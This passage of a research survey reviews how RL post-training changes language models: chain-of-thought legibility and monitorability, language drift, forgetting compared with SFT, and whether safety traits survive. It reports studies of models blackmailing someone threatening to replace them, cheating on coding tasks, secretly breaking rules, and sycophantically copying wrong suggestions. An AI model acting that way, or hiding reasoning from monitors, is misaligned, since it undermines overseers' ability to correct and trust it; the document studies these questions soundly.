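To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points. Three other small models read each fragment without the question and guessed the first model's final answer. In the table, a negative legibility difference means that the RLVR reasoning was harder for these models to follow than the SFT reasoning. The last column compares checkpoints with similar accuracy.

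| Model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The base models often kept writing new questions after their answer, so accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was correct. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its measured gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Its reasoning stayed as legible as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning was harder to follow than after SFT.

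The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the task was familiar to only one model, Qwen, which also differs from the others in size and pretraining. SFT taught the models to copy short, explicit solutions, and the comparison has no measurement from before training, so part of the gap may come from SFT making reasoning clearer rather than RLVR making it more obscure.

The drift in these models was mild. After RLVR, Llama called the $100 price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog" and wrote 2 − 25 = 23 instead of 25 − 2 = 23, but a person can still follow both. However, the wording affected the models' answers. When the researchers replaced the reasoning Qwen wrote after RLVR with its reasoning from another problem, the probability of its original answer fell by 0.84 to 0.92 on average.

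Sullivan and Koller also gave models the reasoning of models trained from different seeds. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was less intelligible between RLVR models than between SFT models. They conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction. However, SFT models might do better on this test just because they were all trained to imitate the same solutions.

### The cost of keeping to one language

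A more visible change occurred in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reasoning switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained without this reward mixed languages more and more during RL. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores.

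Sullivan and Koller cite this drop in performance to support their third theorem, but the drop was small and appeared on only one of two benchmarks. They also point out that bilingual people mix languages, so mixing may not count as drift from human language.

Language drift can be larger when a model reasons much better in one language than in another. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) used GRPO to train instruction-tuned models on translated mathematics problems. On Ukrainian problems, training raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9% but cut the share of Ukrainian words in its output from 82.9% to 0.3%. English attempts succeeded more often, so RL reinforced them, and the model lost its habit of answering in the user's language. On Chinese problems, 94.1% of the same model's words were still in Chinese after training.

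Harder training problems can cause the switch even in a language that the model otherwise keeps. After 2,000 steps of training on school-level problems in Korean, 94.0% of the words Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote on such problems were Korean. When the training set included harder problems, the share was 14.5%. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test was also higher with the harder problems (46.7% versus 27.1%), but practice on more difficult mathematics could explain some of that gain.

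All the remedies tried on the Ukrainian model gave lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO, which reached 70.9%. Less random sampling during training kept 81.2% of the model's words in Ukrainian and gave an accuracy of 65.6%. Training on four languages kept 79.6% and gave 63.5%. A reward for language consistency also kept the reasoning in Ukrainian. These models still ended well above their starting accuracy of 53.8%, so the remedies removed only part of the gain from RL.

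### Whether people and monitors can still follow the reasoning

Drift can go beyond a change of language and make reasoning unreadable. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, with fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They also summarise a study by Jose (2025), which found that frontier models sometimes write unreadable passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing these passages considerably lowers performance. This suggests that the models use text that means nothing to a person. But removing the passages also leaves a model with unusual text to continue from, which might lower performance by itself.

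In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave two weaker models increasingly long parts of each chain and measured how often the weaker models reached the correct answer. Chains from more accurate reasoning models tended to help the weaker models somewhat less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness.

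Some models don't follow this trend. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but came second to last in helping the weaker models. Leaving out GPT-OSS-20B, the next most accurate models were Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which came first and third for helpfulness. The models also differ in many ways besides how much RL they had. A low helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean the language is strange, because a chain of thought in perfect English can skip steps that a weaker model needs.

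Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Developers with access to the full reasoning have reported fairly good results. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes most frontier reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". It also finds that monitors do much better with the reasoning than with only actions and final outputs.

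Drift matters for safety because developers and automated monitors read chains of thought to judge what a model intends and may do next, and they lose that evidence if the text becomes unreadable. Sullivan and Koller expect the problem to grow, since progress depends on RL for tasks that models cannot yet do. They warn that one model may not reliably read another's reasoning, even if both were trained on the same data. Their experiments support this concern for small models, but their theorems do not show that useful performance requires unreadable text.

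Readable reasoning can mislead a monitor too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step affected the final answer and tested whether the text alone revealed which steps mattered. The text revealed this reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when the answer was correct.

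## Why RL often forgets less than further supervised training

RL can damage earlier abilities, but further supervised training usually damages them more for the same gain on a new task. Two groups showed this for small language models in 2025. Both attribute this mainly to RL training on the model's own samples. Why this protects other abilities is less settled, and most of the experiments do not test whether RL preserves what the model learned in an earlier SFT stage.

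### Comparisons at similar gains

SFT on a narrow task can greatly lower a model's scores for general abilities. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or coding, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals. Scores fell by 33.2 points on average. One nutrition model gave a carbohydrate figure when the whole input was "Hello, world!". Errors like this suggest that scores fell partly because the models habitually answer in the format they were trained on.

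To compare SFT with RL at equal gains, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same prompts with SFT or GRPO, using many combinations of settings. For each method, they kept the runs within two points of the best trade-off and fitted a curve through them. The RL runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly flat under RL but fell under SFT, most steeply when training on mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. SFT on science questions produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These curves describe well-tuned runs, so a typical run of either method could do worse.

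Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT examples were correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows results for the two largest models they trained, in percentage points. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, where a negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older, simpler RL algorithm that does not compare each reward with the group's average.

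| Model | Training | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
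| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On the arithmetic puzzles, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT without losing performance on other tasks. On instruction following, SFT lost more on other tasks but also gained more, so this comparison doesn't show which method forgets less for the same gain. The difference was largest on a separate chat benchmark, where Llama's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training, 0.0% after SFT on the puzzles and 42.0% after RL on them. After SFT, the model had probably stopped holding conversations at all.

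Lowering the learning rate did not make SFT match RL. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth in a version of SFT that uses the model's own answers, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes over the data.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was the forward KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task.

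Testing this properly took hundreds of runs, so the experiment used a tiny image network. Given a handwritten digit, the network had to name any digit that was also even or also odd, so "0" and "4" were both correct for a picture of a 2. It first learned this task and clothing recognition together, from 500 images of each. Further training used only the digits, and forgetting was measured by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing. RL rewarded any correct answer. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another chose randomly between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd digits.

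When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL, runs from all the methods fell on one curve, and a quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation. The two sets of SFT labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the amount of forgetting at a given KL was the same for both.

They then constructed ideal SFT labels, which are always correct and otherwise as close as possible to what the network already did. They took the network's starting probabilities for the correct digits and scaled them up to add to 1. For example, if the network sees a picture of a 2 and gives 0.3 to "0", 0.2 to "4" and 0.5 to odd digits, which are wrong, the ideal labels are "0" 60% of the time and "4" 40% of the time. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.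 Both results suggest that the answers a model learns from matter more than whether the algorithm is SFT or RL.

KL and forgetting are less closely related in language models. A quadratic fit accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. In their two smaller models, GRPO always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But when they compared SFT on the larger model's answers with SFT on the model's own answers, the version with the higher KL forgot less in four of six cases.

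Comparisons across tasks are even more puzzling. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, whereas SFT on general knowledge produced a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. The KL of a whole response tends to grow with its length, so values from different tasks may not be comparable. KL on the new task distinguishes RL from SFT fairly well, but this evidence suggests that it poorly predicts which form of SFT forgets least.

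Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot explain why a large shift on one task disrupts others. In the image network, the training steps with the largest KL tended to point in the direction that most increased errors on clothing, but this correlation does not explain why the two are linked.

### Why training on the model's own samples keeps it close

An RL step can only reweight answers that the model already gives. Suppose one samples from a policy π and keeps only the correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the resulting distribution is the nearest one to π that is always correct:

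$$\pi(y\mid \text{correct})=\arg\min_{q\,:\,q\text{ always correct}}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

Their main theorem concerns a procedure that repeatedly filters the samples in this way and fits the policy to those that remain. It converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one under certain conditions, including that each fit is nearly exact and that the set of possible policies has a simple geometric form. Real RL takes one small step at a time instead of fitting the samples nearly exactly, and the set of policies a neural network can represent does not generally have that form.

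In the earlier example with three answers, A and B are correct and start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while C is wrong and starts at 0.6. Of the policies that give C only 1%, the one nearest to the starting policy keeps A three times as likely as B, and its reverse KL from the starting policy is 0.86 nats. RL with small policy-gradient steps ends close to this minimum, at 1.02 nats, with about 95% on A and 4% on B because it favours the likelier answer. The distance that SFT moves depends on how likely the starting policy was to produce its examples. If the examples always contain B, SFT has moved about 2.2 nats by the time B reaches 99%, but if they always contain A, the distance is only about 1.1 nats.

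Both groups also tested whether other differences between RL and SFT could explain the result. One difference is that RL also lowers the probability of wrong answers. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that this was neither necessary nor sufficient for retaining earlier abilities. RL that learned only from correct samples retained them about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses from other sources, forgot about as much as SFT.

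Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and got a similar balance of gains and losses, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against Lai and colleagues (2025), who had attributed RL's lower forgetting to the way it scales updates by relative reward. But for Llama on instruction following, REINFORCE lost 7.7 points while GRPO lost 3.4, and REINFORCE also gained slightly less, so the choice of algorithm may still matter somewhat.

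Chen and colleagues found that "self-SFT" caused heavy forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest. These answers come from exactly the distribution that should limit forgetting under the theory. But after training on general knowledge, the smallest Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after SFT on the larger model's answers. A likely reason is that a few samples per prompt represent the distribution poorly. Over two passes, the model can fit those particular answers and become much more certain of them.

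When the Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each pass, SFT reached at least about the same accuracy as before with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than RL itself. The samples do not need to come from the latest version of the model, so this approach takes much less compute than full RL.

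### Old and new behaviour as two peaks

These results are the opposite of what the usual intuition about KL would suggest. SFT minimises a forward KL, so it might be expected to preserve variety, while RL minimises a reverse KL and might be expected to drop part of its target.

Chen and colleagues resolve this with a simulation in which old and new behaviour are two peaks on a line. When the policy is a single bell curve that starts on the old peak, the intuition holds and forward KL forgets less. By the time the policy has made 90% of the possible gain on the new peak, its overlap with the old peak has dropped by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The result reverses when the policy has two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one between the peaks. Forward KL takes probability from the old peak to cover the new one, and the overlap drops by 0.12. Reverse KL moves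 the spare curve to the new peak and leaves the old curve largely intact. But reverse KL begins to forget when the new peak is very far from the spare curve, so RL may lose its advantage on tasks unlike anything the model can already do.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. Let β be the weight that the policy gives to the old peak. If the peaks do not overlap and the SFT data contain only new behaviour, then

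$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\beta)=\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}+\text{constant}$$

The SFT loss is lowest at β = 0, where β is the weight the policy gives the old peak, so SFT removes the old behaviour even when the policy represents it perfectly. The paper's RL objective is a reverse KL to a target that gives the old peak a weight of α, and is lowest at β = α. The paper also shows that RL barely changes the shape of an old peak that is already correct. The change depends on how much the peaks overlap, and a bound on that overlap shrinks as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between them in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

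The comparison is uneven because the RL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data leave it out. If a tenth of the SFT data showed the old behaviour, SFT would keep a tenth of the probability on the old peak. If the RL target contained only the new peak, RL would drop the old one too. In practice the old behaviour enters the RL target through the KL penalty, but both groups found that RL forgot less than SFT even without the penalty, so the theorems do not explain the groups' main result.

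The analysis also assumes that old and new behaviour compete for probability on the same prompt. A translation request and an arithmetic puzzle are different prompts, so a model can in principle change its answer to one without changing its answer to the other. Training on one can then affect the other only through shared parameters, which the analysis does not model.

### Fitting style at the expense of meaning

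Training on correct answers can cause wrong answers elsewhere if it also teaches a style. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" mean the same thing, but an SFT example contains only one of them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* studies a simple linear model that chooses between two meanings, each with several phrasings, and outputs the phrasing with the highest score.

Suppose the right answer to a prompt is "no", and both phrasings of "no" score 1 while both phrasings of "yes" score 0. SFT on another task then teaches a strong preference for one phrasing of "yes". If that preference carries over to this prompt and moves the two "yes" scores to 1.5 and −1.5, their average is still 0, but the model now answers "yes".

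The paper proves that this can happen even when every example is correct. The model starts out answering an old task perfectly, with no preference among phrasings. SFT on a new task then causes errors on both tasks if the new prompts are off-centre in a certain sense and the examples favour some phrasings, more strongly for one meaning than for the other. RL with exact gradients causes none, because it gives the same update to equally likely phrasings with the same reward. In simulations with eight tasks, RL made some errors when it had only 25 prompts per task, though fewer than SFT at every learning rate. SFT no longer made more errors than RL when the examples used all phrasings equally and each update averaged over many prompts.

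This may account for part of the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured, since their SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, and both probably write differently from a small Qwen model. It cannot explain all of the forgetting, because a model still forgets under self-SFT, which uses its own style.

The theorem has two limits. In the linear model, the errors from SFT vanish if training continues long enough. The second limit matters more for RL after SFT. The proof requires a model with no preference among phrasings, so it does not cover a model fresh from SFT, which has strong preferences. In such a model, policy-gradient steps amplify the likelier of two equally rewarded phrasings.

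### Changes inside the network

Another proposal is that RL forgets less because it changes fewer parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL updates only a small part of the network. In their own runs, Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to the number format. Many developers store parameters in bfloat16, which can represent only steps of about 0.008 near 1, so rounding erases small updates. When Shenfeld and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Rounding may still protect some models from forgetting, as it seemed to in Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's robot experiments.

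The size of the weight changes is also a weak predictor of forgetting. In the image network, different measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and changes in internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, and forward KL for 96%.

RL seems to change a language model's internal representations less than SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to an RL model and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task, and compared how each model's representations of the paragraphs were arranged relative to one another. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement as in the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

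*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* looks at individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a search for the heads that carry the answer to chemistry questions selected 297 of 576. The same search selected about 68% of those heads again after RL and about 52% after SFT. Because each search selects around half of all heads, random selections of the same size would include about 51% of the original set for the RL model and 46% for the SFT model. RL therefore preserved a fair amount of the original set beyond what chance would produce, while SFT preserved very little.

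The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model, so a larger change in output probabilities can go with less forgetting. This does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who measured KL on the new task, while the circuit study measured it on benchmarks for old abilities.

Evidence for the circuit explanation is still limited. It comes from one model, and the search for circuits used questions from the new task, so it does not show whether the heads behind other abilities were preserved. The paper is also unclear about which model RL started from. Its method section describes RL as continuing from the SFT model, but its training plot shows both methods starting from the original model. If RL did follow SFT, the higher overlap would mean that RL restored heads the model had stopped using during SFT.

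### RL that restores what SFT lost

Some evidence does come from RL after SFT. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen on a card game. The model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. The researchers also tested the models on a version where these cards count as 11, 12 and 13.

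During SFT on the original rule, accuracy on the altered rule rose until checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen, then declined. On held-out games with the original rule, loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising, so ordinary validation would not have revealed this decline. PPO on the original rule then recovered much of the lost accuracy on the altered rule, but never raised it above the earlier peak. Results were similar on a navigation task and a task with matrices.

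For Llama, RL helped only when it started from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. In that range, the model succeeded on roughly 40% to 80% of attempts, so RL had both successes and failures to learn from. Without SFT, RL hardly converged because the base model rarely followed the required format.

Jin and colleagues argue that RL restores an ability rather than creating a new one. The training partly supports this, because RL never rewarded the altered rule. They suggest that the reward repairs the model's arithmetic. Many hands have several solutions, and SFT lowers the probability of correct formulas that are missing from its examples, while RL rewards any formula that works.

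RL's failure to beat the earlier peak is weaker evidence. The researchers chose the peak as the best of many checkpoints on 234 test problems, which favours a lucky score, and longer RL might have raised the score further. RL brought back the score without returning the network to its earlier state. Its internal representations were further from those of the best SFT checkpoint after RL than at the end of SFT. The robot policy of Wołczyk and colleagues similarly relearned its task in a different way.

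To locate the change, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into a set of directions and the strength of each direction. Training hardly changed the strengths, and resetting them to earlier values made little difference. Resetting the directions changed accuracy on both rules, more in Llama than in Qwen. Penalising rotation of the main directions during SFT reduced forgetting in early tests.

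This supports using RL to repair excessive SFT. It is weaker evidence that RL preserves what SFT taught, because SFT taught the original rule here, and accuracy on that rule fell slightly during RL even though RL rewarded following it.

### Where the advantage may not hold

The comparisons by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues give some indirect evidence about forgetting of earlier SFT. Both groups started from "instruct" models, which developers had already taught to follow instructions, partly through SFT. They then tested whether RL on other tasks reduced existing abilities, including instruction following, and the average losses were close to zero. But the developers had trained these models in several stages, and neither group had the original SFT examples to check how well the models still fitted them.

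Their conditions also favoured RL. The language models trained with RL had at most 8 billion parameters, the runs lasted one or two passes over the prompts, and the rewards were reliable. Even with on-policy data, OLMo 3 collapsed when Clay and colleagues trained it with random rewards, and the robot model of Hu and colleagues forgot heavily when RL updated all its weights.

Benchmarks can also miss what RL removes. A test of only answerable questions would not show the loss of refusals that Shi and colleagues found, and a test of accuracy alone would not show that a model had stopped answering in Ukrainian. Jin and colleagues cite two further studies from 2025. Kim and colleagues found that RLVR improved accuracy on easier problems but reduced it on harder ones, and Zheng and colleagues found that RL-trained reasoning models were worse than their base models at detecting parody.

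RL on instruction following with GRPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on other tasks by 3.4 points, GRPO's largest loss in the table above. But RL is not necessarily the cause when a reasoning model ignores instructions. Tang and colleagues tested models trained by SFT on worked mathematical reasoning. On problems that also set rules for the format, such as using only lowercase letters, the share of answers that met the rules fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. Many reasoning models have had both kinds of training, so comparing them with their base models cannot separate the two effects.

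RL has done well in some versions of a harder test, training on several tasks in a row. Lai and colleagues found that it forgot less than SFT on a series of tasks with images and text, and Hu and colleagues found much the same for robots trained with low-rank updates. A direct test of RL after SFT would take one SFT checkpoint whose training examples are known, then train one copy with RL and another with SFT until both reached the same score on a new task. Comparing how well the copies still fit the original examples and performed the task those examples taught would show which method had preserved more. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran that experiment.

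## Whether trained-in values and safety behaviour survive RL

Early training gives a model dispositions as well as abilities. The model may learn to refuse dangerous requests, admit ignorance or ask before deleting a user's files. RL for mathematics, coding and tool use often rewards only the finished task, so whether these dispositions survive depends largely on whether they raise that reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

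### Traits that rise and fall with the reward

A reward can favour a trait without ever checking for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. Let *s* be a response's score for some trait, for example 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If each response keeps the same trait score throughout training, the average level *T* of the trait changes by

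$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Suppose 20% of a model's responses show a trait, and a training step multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.1 on average. The trait's share then rises to 22%, whether the reward was for the trait itself or for something that tended to occur with it. The share stays roughly the same only if the trait is about as common in the reinforced responses as in the others.

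Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time carries no information. The prompt asked for a single letter without any working, so copying a fairly reliable suggestion may have been the best strategy for so small a model.

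They also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of GRPO on school-level mathematics. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Five features that correlated with neither stayed near their starting levels overall. This supports the idea that RL leaves unrelated traits alone, but 20 steps is a short run, and sampling noise can add up more over a longer one.

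Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the Price equation can explain past changes but cannot forecast the next one, because it requires the probabilities after each step.

### Values that the reward ignores

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether values from midtraining, an extra round of training on selected documents after pretraining, last through SFT and RLVR. Tice and colleagues (2026) had created fictional news stories, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI system chooses between a good and a harmful action. They found that training on these documents shifted a model's own choices toward those of the AI in the documents.

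OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which the AI behaves well, the second on the same number of documents in which the AI behaves badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training, and ended with similar general abilities.

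The documents had their clearest effect on multiple-choice questions about similar dilemmas. The model trained on good examples scored highest and the one trained on bad examples lowest, even after RL. The gap was smaller than the one Tice and colleagues found, which was roughly 75% against 60%. The gap between the models shrank further on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were less like the documents.

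On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same. The good-example model did better in a scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it. The bad-example model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. OpenAI also tested the models as agents, with chances to break rules secretly and coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

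This is better evidence of limited generalisation than of forgetting. If stories about AI never changed how the model acted as an agent, RL had no such change to erase. The stories did affect answers to the multiple-choice questions. On those, the score of the model with good examples stayed level or fell slightly during RL, while that of the model with bad examples rose and then fell.

RL also improved behaviour that it did not target. Scores on every chat test except the blackmail scenario rose during RL, and models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaving AI may help simply by making the subject more prominent in the model. Another possibility, which the study did not test, is that the models became better at recognising a safety test.

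One of the people who created the documents drew a more hopeful conclusion. The effects on multiple-choice questions and in several chat settings had lasted through heavy RLVR, and some of the agentic tests closest to the documents had improved. The team had spent only about three days creating the documents, so better ones might do more. But the same person accepted that descriptions of good behaviour carry over poorly to agents. They also accepted that the bad examples usually helped as much as the good ones, which makes it hard to credit the improvement to good values that survived RL.

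Geodesic Research, which did the original work, thinks that how far a good starting point can protect a model during RL for capabilities is largely untested. The group is now repeating the midtraining and SFT stages on large open models, then training them with agentic RL to see whether they resist misalignment.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a similar question with production models. It fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data and compared them with the released models. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a programming task and responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and released models had very similar scores. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits, but cautioned that this may not hold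 for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

Equal averages do not prove that the same behaviours persisted. If two models each answer 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts unsafely and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only about 10 prompts, and their outcomes differ on about 180. Comparing the models prompt by prompt, as Harmon and colleagues did for factual questions, would reveal such differences, but each prompt would need several samples because even an unchanged model's answers vary. Later stages could also weaken a behaviour and then restore it. The team trained the SFT-only models for its comparison, so those models may differ from the checkpoints where production RL began.

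SFT data may carry traits that came from RL. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from the same DeepMind team, examines why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove a bad trait. It traces two traits of SFT-only Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the teacher model that wrote the SFT responses. Having a different teacher answer a small set of prompts removed these traits, but dropping those prompts did not. If the teacher acquired a trait through RL, SFT can pass it on to a model that has had no RL.

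### Behaviour that the reward favours

Developers can reward values during RL instead of relying on earlier training to survive it. In another 2026 study, OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. This improved the model's behaviour on many alignment tests outside the training data, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

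Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO. The model improved on subjects held out of training and became more resistant to prompts that asked it to adopt a bad persona. Results on two other models were much weaker. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. Resisting a hostile prompt differs from resisting further training, so these results do not show that the new traits would last through another round of RL with a different reward.

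A reward can also discourage a bad trait. Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the task reward whenever a response shows the trait, but they did not test this. The method needs a reliable way to score the trait, and a model might learn to avoid the penalty without losing the trait.

### Behaviour that later training opposes

Later training is more likely to weaken a behaviour when the training data contradicts it. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* tested this by editing the weights of five models so that they refused less often or gave shorter answers, then training them further with SFT or RLHF. The edited behaviour persisted when the new data did not contradict it and weakened when the data did. Even when the behaviour largely reverted, further training had undone less than 2% of the weight edit. The model had apparently developed other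 pathways that bypassed the edit. The weight changes that produced a behaviour can therefore remain after the behaviour is lost, although behaviour inserted by a direct edit may respond to training differently from behaviour learned through SFT.

RL on answerable questions works against admissions of ignorance in the same way, which fits the loss of refusals that Shi and colleagues found.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports that safety training lasted surprisingly well through later helpfulness training. Plaut used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses while limiting how far it moves from a reference model. DPO does not sample new responses during training, so the study provides little direct evidence about online RL.

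The agents carried out simulated tasks with tools, and a second language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug without giving the new amount. A safe agent asks for it, while an unsafe one guesses. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters tended to act at once, so Plaut trained them for safety and then for helpfulness. He measured how much of the safety gain remained:

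$$\text{Persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here *S* is the average safety score after the training named in the subscript. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means that it removed the entire safety gain. The same formula with the roles swapped measures whether helpfulness survives later safety training. A lower β lets DPO change the model more.

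| Starting model | Safety, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training, but later safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain. The limit on how far training could move the model cannot easily explain this difference, because it was the same in both orders. Plaut suggests that a safety-trained model may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so further training changes it little.

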